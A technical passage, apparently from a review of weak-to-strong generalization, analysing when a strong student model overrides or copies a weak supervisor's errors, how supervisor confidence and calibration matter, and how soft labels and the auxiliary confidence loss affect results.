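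The mix of errors the student copies also depends on how common unsure items are. The calibrated supervisor makes 281 errors at 0.55 confidence and 19 at 0.95. If the student overrides about half of the unsure errors and none of the confident ones, it copies about 141 unsure errors and 19 confident ones. Unsure errors then make up 88% of the mistakes it copies, even though the student overrides only unsure errors.

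Experiments that discard unsure labels also give indirect evidence. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained eight students on multiple-choice questions, using either randomly chosen weak labels or the same number of the supervisor's most confident labels. Compared with random selection, choosing by confidence changed the students' accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.4 percentage points. Choosing with a small network that predicted from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was right raised accuracy by 1.0 to 6.2 points.

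This could support the margin view, because removing unsure errors would help little if students were already overriding them. It would also help little if confidence was bad at picking out errors, or if the supervisor was most confident on easy questions from which the student could learn nothing. In another run, the researchers measured confidence after putting five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt, and selecting by this measure gained between 0.4 and 3.2 points over random choice. Researchers who group errors by confidence therefore have to specify how they measured it, since the prompt can change which answers a model is confident in.

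### Unsure errors may be easier items

Even if someone published rates showing that students override unsure errors twice as often as confident ones, the difference could have nothing to do with the confidence in the labels. A supervisor may be unsure because it has some evidence for the right answer, which a student with better representations can also use. Its confident errors may be on trick questions that mislead any model.

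Here is an illustration with 100 errors of each kind. The ceiling model is the same strong model trained on true labels.

| | Unsure errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Student corrects | 60 | 30 |
| Ceiling model gets right | 90 | 45 |
| Student's corrections as a share of the ceiling model's correct answers | 67% | 67% |

The student corrects 60% of the unsure errors and 30% of the confident ones. But the ceiling model, which never saw the supervisor's labels, is also right twice as often on the unsure items. If the ceiling model got every item the student corrected right, the student corrects two-thirds of the items it could be expected to know in both groups, and the supervisor's confidence doesn't help predict which of those items it corrects.

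The totals alone don't determine how often the student corrected the items the ceiling model got right, so the condition about which items the student corrected matters. In the unsure group, the ceiling model missed only 10 items, so at least 50 of the student's 60 corrections are among the 90 the ceiling model got right. The student therefore corrected between 56% and 67% of those 90. In the confident group, the ceiling model missed 55 items, and all 30 of the student's corrections could be among them. The student's rate on the items the ceiling model got right could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 67%. Finding the exact rates requires matching the two models' answers item by item.

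A hundred errors in each group is also too few to show that the rates are equal. The comparison with the ceiling model leaves only 90 and 45 items, so the difference between two rates of 67% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

Goel and colleagues found an average override rate of 71.9% over 180 training runs. That rate already counts only held-out items that the ceiling model got right. Splitting it by the supervisor's confidence would need only the saved predictions. The split wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since the ceiling model may be barely right on one item and certain of another. It would be better to compare items on which the ceiling model gave the true answer a similar probability.

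A forecasting study shows that difficulty can completely account for an apparent effect of uncertainty. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tests whether a council of AI advisors forecasts prices more accurately when its members agree. The council's average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of cases with the least disagreement and 21.1 points in the quarter with the most, but the error of a baseline that always predicts no change in price also rose, from 9.9 to 21.2 points. Relative to this baseline, the council's error hardly varied with disagreement (a difference of −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 0.7). The advisors mostly disagreed about prices that were going to move a lot, which are hard for any forecaster to predict. The baseline controls for difficulty here, as the ceiling model does for overrides.

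In weak-to-strong training, the confound may arise even with hard labels. According to Shin and colleagues, the inputs a supervisor is unsure about often contain hard patterns that only the student can use.

Mistakes in the reference answers could exaggerate the difference further. If 2% of the "true" answers are wrong, about 7 of the calibrated supervisor's 375 labels at 0.95 would probably count as errors even though the supervisor was right. Only about 19 confident errors are expected in total, so these could be a large share of them. A good student would agree with the supervisor on those items and appear to be copying confident errors.

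A correlation between the supervisor's confidence and the errors the student copies can still be useful. Someone who can afford to check 500 labels by hand could use it to prioritize the errors the student is likely to copy, without knowing why confidence predicts them. The reason does matter to someone who plans to change the confidence, for example by softening all the labels in the hope of getting more overrides.

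### Changing only the probabilities

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing only the supervisor's confidence in its wrong answers. The experimenter trains a supervisor, has it label a pool of yes-or-no items, and uses the true answers to find its errors. She makes two copies of the training set. Every wrong label gives the supervisor's answer a probability of 0.55 in one copy and 0.95 in the other. The items, the chosen answers and all the correct labels stay the same. She trains the same student on each copy and compares its answers on the items the supervisor got wrong. Since each item appears in both copies, differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

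Setting the supervisor's confidence directly also solves the shortage of confident errors. A supervisor that is 75% accurate on 5,000 items makes 1,250 errors, and the experimenter can set the confidence for all of them to 0.95.

For a fair comparison, both copies should have the same learning rate, regularization and stopping time, because Li and Cai point out that retuning a learner's settings for each set of labels changes how it responds to them. Each copy needs several training runs, since some answers will change between runs anyway. The experimenter should also lower the confidence of some correct labels to check whether the student starts to contradict those too. A gain in accuracy in this experiment wouldn't amount to a usable training method, because softening only the wrong labels requires knowing which ones are wrong.

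It may seem more efficient to use a single training set, with half the errors set to 0.55 at random and the other half to 0.95. This tests something narrower, namely whether an error's own label matters. Take the earlier group of inputs that the student can't tell apart, where 60% of the labels are wrong and the correct labels have 0.9 confidence:

| Confidence of the wrong labels | Student's probability for the true answer | Result |
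|---|---|---|
| All at 0.55 | 0.63 | Overrides every error |
| Half at 0.55, half at 0.95 | 0.51 | Overrides every error |
| All at 0.95 | 0.39 | Copies every error |

With the mixed labels, the override rate is 100% for both unsure and confident errors, so the experimenter would conclude that confidence has no effect. Yet changing all the labels together lowers the rate from 100% to zero. Running both versions would show how much of any effect comes from an item's own label and how much from the labels on similar items.

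With more than two possible answers, an experimenter who lowers the supervisor's confidence in a wrong answer must also choose which answer receives the probability removed from it. Moving it to the true answer reduces the margin but also gives the student evidence about which answer is true. Moving it to another wrong answer can reduce the margin just as much without giving that evidence. If students override more errors only when the true answer receives the probability, the increase comes from the support for that answer rather than from the supervisor's doubt alone.

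Finally, she should measure overrides on both training items and new ones. Goel and colleagues found that students reverted to their initial answers more often on new items, so changing the labels could have a large effect on training items and a small one on new items.

The margin view predicts more overrides when the supervisor's confidence in the wrong labels is 0.55 than when it is 0.95, especially where correct and wrong labels are nearly balanced. Where correct labels clearly outweigh the wrong ones, it predicts overrides at either level. For example, seven correct labels at 0.9 outweigh three wrong ones even at 0.95.

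The neighbour view predicts that the override rate will stay about the same, because the theorems by Lang and colleagues use only the supervisor's chosen answers, which the experiment doesn't change. Correctly labelled neighbours force some overrides, and the number they force could change only if the new probabilities made the student fit the correct labels less well or treat neighbours less alike. The theorems cover hard labels, so applying them here goes somewhat beyond what was proved. The view also predicts that, at both levels of confidence, the student will override errors with many correctly labelled neighbours much more often than errors with few.

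If whether a student overrides an error depends on how well it can reproduce that error, the effect of the supervisor's confidence should vary with the kind of error. In the earlier example of a linear student, raising the confidence of a wrong label from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers the student's score by 0.16 if it reproduces 20% of the error, and by 0.76 if it reproduces 95%. But the student that reproduces 95% already copies the wrong label at 0.55, so its answer doesn't change. The experimenter should therefore record the student's probabilities as well as its overrides, because overrides alone could miss the largest effects.

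The supervisor's confidence in an error and how easily the student can reproduce it could both affect whether the student overrides it, so the most informative experiment would vary them separately. The experimenter could start from true labels, flip some at random, and flip an equal number by a simple rule, such as one based on input length. Both kinds of error would have a confidence of 0.55 in one training set and 0.95 in another. If students override random errors at 0.95 more often than systematic errors at 0.55, confidence isn't the main factor. If they override the systematic errors at 0.55 more often, it probably is. The open models that EleutherAI used would be a reasonable choice for this experiment, since the student consistently outperformed its supervisor across the 21 language datasets.

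## Supervisor calibration and the choice between probabilities and bare labels

Someone training a strong student can't soften only the wrong labels, but they can choose between soft and hard labels for the whole training set. Soft labels contain more information, since hard labels can be derived from them, but this helps to correct errors only if the supervisor is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. That has to be true among inputs the student treats alike, and calibration over a whole dataset doesn't guarantee it.

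### When the probabilities help

By the averaging argument behind the margin view, a student that can't tell the inputs in a group apart gives them all the average of their labels. Here are two groups of yes-or-no items, each with a single true answer:

| Wrong labels | Correct labels | Student's probability for the true answer, soft labels | Student's probability for the true answer, hard labels |
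|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, at 0.60 confidence | 40%, at 0.90 confidence | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30%, at 0.95 confidence | 70%, at 0.55 confidence | 0.40 | 0.70 |

In the first group, described earlier, the supervisor is unsure of its mistakes, so the student corrects all of them when trained on soft labels but copies all of them when trained on hard labels. In the second group, the supervisor is sure of its errors and unsure of its correct answers. The student now corrects every error when trained on hard labels. When trained on soft labels, it repeats the errors and also gets wrong the 70% of items that the supervisor had right.

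Comparing the supervisor's average confidence with its accuracy wouldn't show which kind of label to use. In the first group, the supervisor looks badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.72 and an accuracy of 40%, yet soft labels work. In the second group, soft labels fail even though the supervisor looks roughly calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 70%.

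Temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting a model's confidence, can produce labels anywhere between the two kinds. It divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant *β*. Values above 1 soften the labels, and values below 1 sharpen them until they are practically hard. In the first group, the student stops correcting the errors when *β* falls below about 0.25, where a confidence of 0.60 becomes 0.83. In the second group, it starts correcting them when *β* falls below about 0.22, where 0.55 becomes 0.71. Adjusting the supervisor's confidence can therefore change which errors the student overrides, even though the supervisor's answers stay the same.

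With more than two possible answers, soft labels can teach a student the right answer even when the supervisor never chooses it, which hard labels can't do. Suppose the true answer is A for a whole group of items. On half of them, the supervisor gives B a probability of 0.5, A 0.4 and C 0.1. On the other half, it gives C 0.5, A 0.4 and B 0.1. It never chooses A, so the hard labels never include A. But the soft labels average 0.4 for A and 0.3 for each of the others, so a student that learns these averages answers A every time. The supervisor's low confidence helps here only because its second choice is right.

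### Calibration has to hold within groups

Suppose a supervisor says "yes" with 70% probability on every item in a dataset. In one half of the data the true answer is always "yes", and in the other half it is "yes" 40% of the time. The supervisor is right on 70% of all items, so it is perfectly calibrated. A student that can distinguish the halves but not the items within them learns a probability of 0.7 in each. It therefore answers "yes" everywhere and repeats all of the supervisor's errors, getting 60% of the second half wrong. Bare labels would give the same result, since they would all be "yes".

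An averaging student needs the supervisor's average probability of "yes" in each of the student's groups to be on the same side of one half as the true share of "yes". If the supervisor's probabilities are calibrated within a group, the two are equal, and soft labels lead the student to the best single answer for that group.

Hard labels have no such guarantee. Imagine 100 items that a student can't tell apart. On 75 of them the supervisor gives "yes" 0.6, and 45 of these are "yes". On the other 25 it gives "yes" 0.04, and one of these is "yes". With soft labels the student's probability of "yes" is 0.46, so it answers "no" and is right on 54 items. With hard labels 75% of the labels are "yes", so it answers "yes" and is right on 46. (The supervisor itself is right on 69, because it can tell the two kinds of item apart. A stronger student presumably could too.)

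A supervisor can be calibrated over the whole dataset and still have a group like the one with 30% confident errors. Suppose that group has 100 items and the supervisor gives its 30 wrong labels a confidence of 0.95. If it also gives 0.95 to 570 correct labels elsewhere, it is right 95% of the time at that level. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, but the labels may not have been calibrated within the groups that mattered for their students. They also found that, even with well-calibrated labels, training only on the 5% to 20% of items in each class where the supervisor was most confident helped only when the labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy. By 70% to 80% accuracy it no longer helped.

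Multicalibration means calibration within many groups at once. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) adapts two standard adjustments, temperature scaling and Platt scaling, to cases without clean labels. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. The paper cites earlier experiments in which such simple adjustments were competitive with methods that have theoretical guarantees. But both adjustments depend only on the supervisor's original score, so items that start with the same probability end with the same probability. They can't help the supervisor that assigns 70% to every item, which is already calibrated overall and would pass a standard check.

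An adjustment that works well on one kind of data may also fail on another. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that the language model Qwen3-14B states in words when it answers factual questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.178 on the TriviaQA dataset and averaged 0.542 on three other question sets. After they adjusted the confidence using TriviaQA, the ECE fell to 0.013 on that dataset but was still 0.274 on the others.

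In weak-to-strong training, the relevant groups are those the student can distinguish, but the supervisor may be unable to recognize them. Checking the supervisor's calibration within these groups would require a way to find them and true labels for each.

### Bounds on the student's calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's calibration to the supervisor's. They consider classification with soft labels and use the marginal calibration error, which checks the probability of every possible answer rather than only the chosen one:

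MCE(*f*) = Σᵢ E |*f*ᵢ(*x*) − P(answer *i* is correct, given *f*ᵢ(*x*))|

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that model *f* assigns to answer *i* on input *x*, and E is the average over inputs. The error ranges from 0 to 2. With two answers, it is twice the ECE.

Let *D* be the disagreement between supervisor and student, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the student's probabilities from the supervisor's. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and minimizing it amounts to minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss on soft labels. Their Theorem 2 is

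|MCE(student) − MCE(supervisor)| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−*D*))

For example, if *D* is 0.01 on a yes-or-no task, the student's ECE should be within 0.10 of the supervisor's, and if *D* is 0.1, within 0.31. A student that closely imitates its supervisor would therefore be about as well or badly calibrated as its supervisor. A companion theorem shows that the student's error, also measured by KL divergence, can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times √*D*, so a student can't improve much on its supervisor without disagreeing with it.

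The calibration theorem can't be true for every pair of models, however. Suppose the supervisor that assigns "yes" a probability of 70% everywhere has a student that assigns it 71% in the half where the answer is always "yes" and 69% in the half where the answer is "yes" 40% of the time. *D* is only about 0.00024, so by the theorem the student's marginal calibration error should be at most 0.03. But the student's probability is 0.29 too low in the first half and 0.29 too high in the second, which makes the marginal calibration error 0.58.

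The bound does hold if any two inputs that get the same probability from either model, student or supervisor, also get the same probability from the other. This is a significant restriction in weak-to-strong training, where the student is useful largely because it can distinguish inputs that the supervisor can't. The student in the example has learned something that the supervisor hasn't, but its calibration error makes it look much worse.

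The experiments by Yao and colleagues fit the general pattern anyway. They took pairs of chatbot replies in which people had marked the less harmful one, and split them into three sets of 4,000: one to train the supervisor on true labels, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. The models came from the open GPT-2 and Pythia families, and the students trained on soft labels. Larger students tended to have a higher ECE. For a given student, ECE first fell and then rose as the supervisor got larger, which the researchers interpret as a trade-off between the supervisor's calibration and the disagreement between the two models.

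They then trained students for more epochs, so that they imitated their supervisors more closely. The smallest models served as supervisors:

| Supervisor | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.45% | 0.049 |
| GPT-2-Base | 90.95% | 0.042 |

With more epochs, the larger students' accuracy and ECE both fell toward the supervisor's, and GPT-2-XL became less accurate than its supervisor, GPT-2-Base. These students became better calibrated as they lost accuracy, presumably by copying more errors, so good calibration in a student doesn't show that it overrides its supervisor's mistakes.

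Averages like *D* and the calibration error also don't determine which errors a student overrides. The calibrated supervisor gives 625 labels at 0.55 confidence, 281 of them wrong, and 375 at 0.95. A student can override a label at 0.55 by moving its probability just past one half, which adds about 0.005 to the total disagreement. One student could override all 281 wrong labels at 0.55, and another could override 281 of the 344 correct ones. *D* would be about 0.0014 for both students, but the first would be right on 98.1% of the items and the second on 41.9%.

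In the same calculation with soft labels, moving the student's prediction just past one half adds about 0.49 to the total disagreement for an item labeled 0.95, roughly a hundred times as much as for one labeled 0.55. With hard labels, the student's loss at one half is 0.69 for both items. Hard labels therefore make confident errors no harder to override than unsure ones, but they also make unsure errors harder to correct than soft labels do.

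### Students that inherit overconfidence

Xi and colleagues also tested what happens when a model trains on another model's stated confidence, using self-distillation rather than weak-to-strong training. A version of Qwen3-14B that reasons before answering responded to TriviaQA questions, ending each response with an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The researchers then fine-tuned the student, the base version of the same model, on 10,000 of these responses.

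In one run, the researchers left the confidence as it was. In another, they replaced it with the score of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before the answer and estimates whether the answer will be right. The results on the three question sets that weren't used for training were:

| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.542 | 25.8% |
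| Student trained on the original confidence | 0.522 | 28.1% |
| Student trained on the probe's confidence | 0.113 | 27.9% |

The student trained on the teacher's original confidence numbers was almost as overconfident as the teacher. Replacing those numbers removed most of the overconfidence but hardly changed the student's accuracy. The experiment doesn't test whether the teacher's confidence affects which errors a student copies, because both runs used hard labels for the answers, and the confidence was a number the student learned to write after its answer. With soft labels, the probabilities directly determine how strongly the student learns each answer.

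More accurate confidence labels didn't always produce a better-calibrated student. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the researchers labeled each training question with either the probe's score or the share of sampled answers that were right. The share was much closer to the model's true accuracy on the question, with a typical error of 0.066 against 0.255 for the probe. But the student trained on the shares had an expected calibration error of 0.109, compared with 0.023 for the student trained on the probe's scores.

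The researchers think the student can learn the probe's pattern because the probe reads information that the model already represents. The measured accuracy also varies in ways that the model's activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorize those variations question by question. This resembles the earlier argument that a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can reproduce. By the same reasoning, a calibrated supervisor may fail to pass on its calibration.

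Better calibration also did not fix some confident errors. When the original model gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, every measure of confidence stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89, with the probe averaging 0.67. Such consistent errors are probably among the easiest for a student to learn, and in this experiment neither the probe nor the student trained on it could detect them.

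### Correcting errors without the supervisor's confidence

Students can also correct their supervisor's errors when trained only on hard labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can approach perfect accuracy even when its supervisor's accuracy approaches 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no task.

The proof assumes a very simple setting in which the features are Gaussian and a few directions vary much more than the rest. The true answer depends only on the sign of the input's component along one of those directions, which stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Both models are linear, and each uses the smallest weights that fit its training labels exactly. The student can represent everything the supervisor can, so it could in principle copy all of the supervisor's errors,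 including those on new inputs.

On a new input, the student's score is a multiple *λ* of the true signal plus random noise of standard size. Its accuracy is then

½ + arctan(*λ*)/*π*

Within certain limits on the amount of data, *λ* grows without bound and the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the student has enough weak labels. With too few, *λ* shrinks to zero and the student does no better than guessing. The theorem uses hard labels, but Wu and Sahai remark that using the supervisor's real-valued scores instead would change only constants, not which of the two outcomes occurs.

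Constants can still matter a lot in a real dataset. For instance, if soft labels raised *λ* from 1 to 2, the student's accuracy would rise from 75% to 85%. The remark means that a student in this model can succeed without the supervisor's confidence, but leaves open whether the confidence would help at a realistic size.

Wu and Sahai do see value in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, but for a different reason. When there are many classes, an ordinary hard label marks one class as right and all the others as wrong. With 1,000 classes and 10,000 items, each class has only about ten positive examples. They compare this with labels that can mark several classes as right. If each class applied to half of the items, it would have 5,000 positive examples. They argue that a student can sometimes succeed when trained on such labels from a weak supervisor but fail when trained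 on the same number of correct single-class labels. They suggest that soft labels may help for a similar reason.

This advantage comes from information about many classes per item. It doesn't depend on whether the supervisor is less confident in its errors, and it largely disappears when there are only two answers. The result is therefore not evidence that giving students the supervisor's probabilities helps them reject confident errors on yes-or-no tasks.

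The chess experiment by Burns and colleagues used hard labels. The students trained for five epochs on the supervisor's top moves for 50,000 puzzles, without the probabilities it gave to other moves. Larger students still agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, as on the language tasks, so the students didn't need information about the supervisor's confidence to override it.

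Some of these overrides may have replaced one wrong move with another, and the agreement figures also include puzzles that the supervisor got right. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap on chess, so some of their extra disagreement may well have been unhelpful. But in the runs where a student beat its supervisor, the student must have corrected some of the supervisor's errors after training on hard labels alone.

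Those corrections may have come from what the student already knew. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, and some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model without training on the puzzles. Training on weak labels may therefore preserve some existing knowledge and damage some of it. Burns and colleagues didn't report a soft-label version of this experiment, so we can't tell from it how the students would have done with soft labels.

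### Direct comparisons

The most direct recent comparisons of soft and hard labels come from dataset distillation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic or selected examples. *X-AVDD* (2026) does this for video clips with sound. On a dataset of musical performances, a student trained on one example per class reached 21.6% accuracy with hard labels and 30.8% with a combination of hard and soft labels. With 50 examples per class, the figures were 71.9% and 78.4%. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to images and reports that soft labels did as well as or better than hard ones at every dataset size tested.

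These gains are large, but we can't learn much from them about a weak supervisor's errors. In dataset distillation, the labels usually come from a network trained on the full dataset, which makes it a good teacher for the task. With a single example per class, the student also has very little else to learn from, so a label that shows which other classes the example resembles helps a lot. A weak supervisor's probabilities may contain less of this information, and a yes-or-no task has no additional classes for an example to resemble.

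The self-distillation results described earlier are more mixed. Hard labels produced most of the improvement in Takanami and colleagues' model, but hiding the teacher's margin helped Jeong and Chung's students only at the higher noise level.

No published study seems to directly compare soft labels, which are probabilities, with bare labels in weak-to-strong training itself. EleutherAI used soft labels throughout its main experiments. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* estimates probabilities for individual tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces one at a time, so that students can train on soft labels when the task is to write text rather than choose an answer. Extending soft labels to these tasks doesn't establish how they affect the supervisor's confident errors.

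A comparison would be easy to run, since one set of saved supervisor predictions can supply both kinds of label. It should include a third student, trained on soft labels with the same chosen answers but with the confidence levels randomly shuffled across items. Real soft labels have less extreme targets than hard labels, and they also indicate which answers the supervisor doubted. Shuffling keeps the less extreme targets but removes the information about which answers were in doubt.

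If the averaging argument is right, a student trained on shuffled labels will give about the same answers as one trained on hard labels, because shuffling gives wrong and correct labels the same average confidence. If the student trained on shuffled labels instead corrects as many errors as one trained on real soft labels, the benefit comes from softer targets, and the supervisor's lower confidence in its wrong labels contributes little.

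## Training methods that help students resist confident errors

Researchers have also tried to change training so that students correct more errors. Their methods use different information, such as the student's current answer or estimates of what the student knows or whether each label is right. If the supervisor's confidence determines which errors a student copies, methods that account for it should do better than those that don't.

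### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

The best-known method is the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to their plain fine-tuning. It replaces the supervisor's soft label with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's soft label + *α* × student's hardened answer

A hardened answer puts all the probability on one option. The weight *α* sets how much the student trains on its own answer. It is unrelated to the error rate *α* in the expansion theorems.

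Suppose the supervisor is wrong about a yes-or-no item with confidence *w*, and the student currently has it right. The soft label gives the true answer 1 − *w* and the student's hardened answer gives it 1, so the target gives it

(1 − *α*)(1 − *w*) + *α* = 1 − (1 − *α*)*w*

This is above one half, and so favours the right answer, when

*w* < 1 / (2(1 − *α*))

At *α* = 0.25 the limit is 0.67, so the target favours the student's answer when the supervisor is wrong with confidence 0.55, but not with confidence 0.95. At *α* = 0.5 the limit is 1, so the target favours the student's answer unless the supervisor is completely certain.

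The same arithmetic works against the student when it is the one making the mistake. The table gives the target's probability for the true answer:

| Weight *α* | Student right, supervisor wrong at 0.55 | Student right, supervisor wrong at 0.95 | Student wrong, supervisor right at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

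When *α* is 0.5 or higher, the loss reinforces the student's mistakes as reliably as its correct answers. It also raises the target probability of errors that both models make above the supervisor's own probability. If the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 and the student agrees, the target at *α* = 0.5 is 0.775.

Averaging over similar inputs doesn't remove this danger. In the earlier group with 60% wrong labels, plain training copies every error if the wrong labels all have 0.95 confidence, but a student that already answers correctly will keep the right answer if *α* is above about 0.18. If the wrong labels all have 0.55 confidence, plain training corrects every error, but a student that starts out wrong will stay wrong if *α* is above about 0.21. The loss helps only if the student is mostly right by the time *α* becomes large.

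Burns and colleagues raised the weight *α* steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. With a final weight of 0.5, the target starts to favour a student's correct answer after about 4% of training if the supervisor's confidence in its error is 0.55, and after about 19% if it is 0.95. Until then, the labels can still pull the student toward the error. After the warm-up, the supervisor's confidence can't change which answer the target favours.

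Burns and colleagues hardened the student's answer to "yes" when its probability of "yes" exceeded a threshold, which they reset for every batch so that exactly half the items counted as "yes". The hardened answer can therefore differ from the one the student prefers. Resetting the threshold presumably keeps the student from drifting toward one answer and then reinforcing it, but real batches are rarely split evenly. In a random batch of 32 items from balanced classes, the number of true "yes" items differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average, so even a perfect student would have about two answers hardened the wrong way. Burns and colleagues found that balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped considerably in a few cases. Balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers.

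### Results at large and small gaps

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. It also helped little or hurt performance on some datasets, for example when the student and supervisor were close in size.

This is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic. A very large student can probably answer many of the questions correctly before training on any weak labels, so its own answers are worth reinforcing. The same method reinforces more mistakes when the student is not much better than its supervisor.

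Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss reduced agreement with the supervisor mainly on items the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. Students trained with this loss also overfitted less. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using true labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by 15 points with plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

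None of these figures separates confident errors from unsure ones. Another loss that Burns and colleagues tried, the product loss, offers a better clue to the role of confidence. It multiplies the supervisor's and the student's probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to sum to one, so the target favors the answer of the more confident model. Suppose the student assigns the true answer a probability of 0.8. The target probability for that answer is 0.77 if the supervisor assigns 0.55 to the wrong answer, but only 0.17 if the supervisor assigns it 0.95. In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain training but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss, which mostly ignores how sure the supervisor is.

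That is weak evidence for ignoring the supervisor's confidence, because Burns and colleagues didn't fully tune the alternatives and the two losses differ in other ways, such as the batch threshold.

They also tested methods closer to the other two explanations. In one, the student rephrased each input, and an extra loss term penalized it for answering the two versions differently. According to the theory of Lang and colleagues, this robustness should help correct labels spread to mislabelled neighbours, but the method did not improve results on the datasets tested. To make errors harder to reproduce, they tried stronger weight penalties, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change, but none of these helped significantly.

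These failures are weak evidence against either explanation. The students may already have answered most paraphrases alike, in which case the extra term could change little. Burns and colleagues note that their students were already bad at imitating weak labels, and that regularization could matter more when a student can fit the labels well. A general restriction may also make it harder to learn the right answers.

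### EleutherAI's loss comparisons

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and 8-billion-parameter student described earlier. It set *α* to 0.5 and the threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions. The loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 informative datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135 on a paired *t*-test and 0.079 on a Wilcoxon test, both one-sided).

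A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, would give *p* = 0.013 for 16 wins out of 21. Tests that also use the size of each difference give less favourable results, so the wins were probably small compared with some of the losses. A test chosen after seeing the results doesn't provide good evidence, but the count suggests that the training loss often helps a little.

The result is consistent with the large gain at OpenAI. EleutherAI estimates that its student had about 256 times its supervisor's training compute, assuming that compute grows with the square of a model's size. The largest gap at OpenAI was much wider. EleutherAI looked at the part of OpenAI's curves that corresponds to its own gap and found that the loss had little effect there too.

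The team also tried leaving the student's own answer soft, which turns the extra term into a penalty on the student's entropy and pushes the student toward certainty. With equal weights, and if the student can fit each label separately, this push is never strong enough to keep the student on the right answer when the label is wrong. Even if the label gave the wrong answer a probability of only 0.55, the student would end up giving it 0.76. So an entropy penalty can make a student more confident without making it more independent of its supervisor.

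Another loss applied the supervisor's labels only to items on which the student was still unsure. The cut-off was the median confidence of those labels. EleutherAI didn't find either of these losses convincingly better than cross-entropy.

In another experiment, the trained student relabelled its training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement, even though the new labels should have been more accurate than the supervisor's. Presumably, a copy of the same model could easily reproduce the student's remaining mistakes.

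### Using the student's answer where it knows the answer

The confidence loss reinforces the student's answers equally, regardless of whether they are right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a method that tries to identify the right ones. The student, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, answered questions from ARC, a dataset of science questions with known answers. The researchers used the results to train a classifier that predicts whether the student knows the answer to a question. They call its score P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

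The student then trained on weak labels for a different dataset. Where P(IK) was above 0.8, it trained on its own answer instead of the supervisor's. Elsewhere it trained on a smoothed label that was 90% the supervisor's label and 10% a weighted average of the labels in the batch, with more weight on inputs that the student represented similarly.

Where P(IK) is high, the student ignores the supervisor's label, so it treats an error made with 0.95 confidence the same as one made with 0.55. Even if all the neighbours gave the true answer with certainty, smoothing alone would reduce a confidence of 0.95 to no less than 0.855, and could flip a label only if the supervisor's confidence was below about 0.56. The method therefore relies almost entirely on the student's judgement of what it knows to correct confident errors.

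The researchers compared PGR on three yes-or-no datasets with two supervisors, GPT-2 and a Qwen model of 1.8 billion parameters:

| Supervisor and dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Product loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
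| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The confidence loss lowered accuracy on BoolQ when GPT-2 was the supervisor. The student scored 62.2%, below both plain fine-tuning (65.9%) and GPT-2 itself (64.9%). The same student reached 89.9% with true labels, so it could learn the task, but under GPT-2's supervision it was getting about a third of the answers wrong. Reinforcing its answers at that stage probably made many of its mistakes harder to correct. The same loss helped on BoolQ with the better supervisor, so a large gap between the models does not guarantee that the loss will work.

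In these experiments the product loss did about as well as the confidence loss, and clearly better in one case. This weakens the impression from the OpenAI experiments that it is better to ignore the supervisor's confidence. As long as the loss takes the student's own answer into account, it may not matter much whether it also uses the supervisor's confidence.

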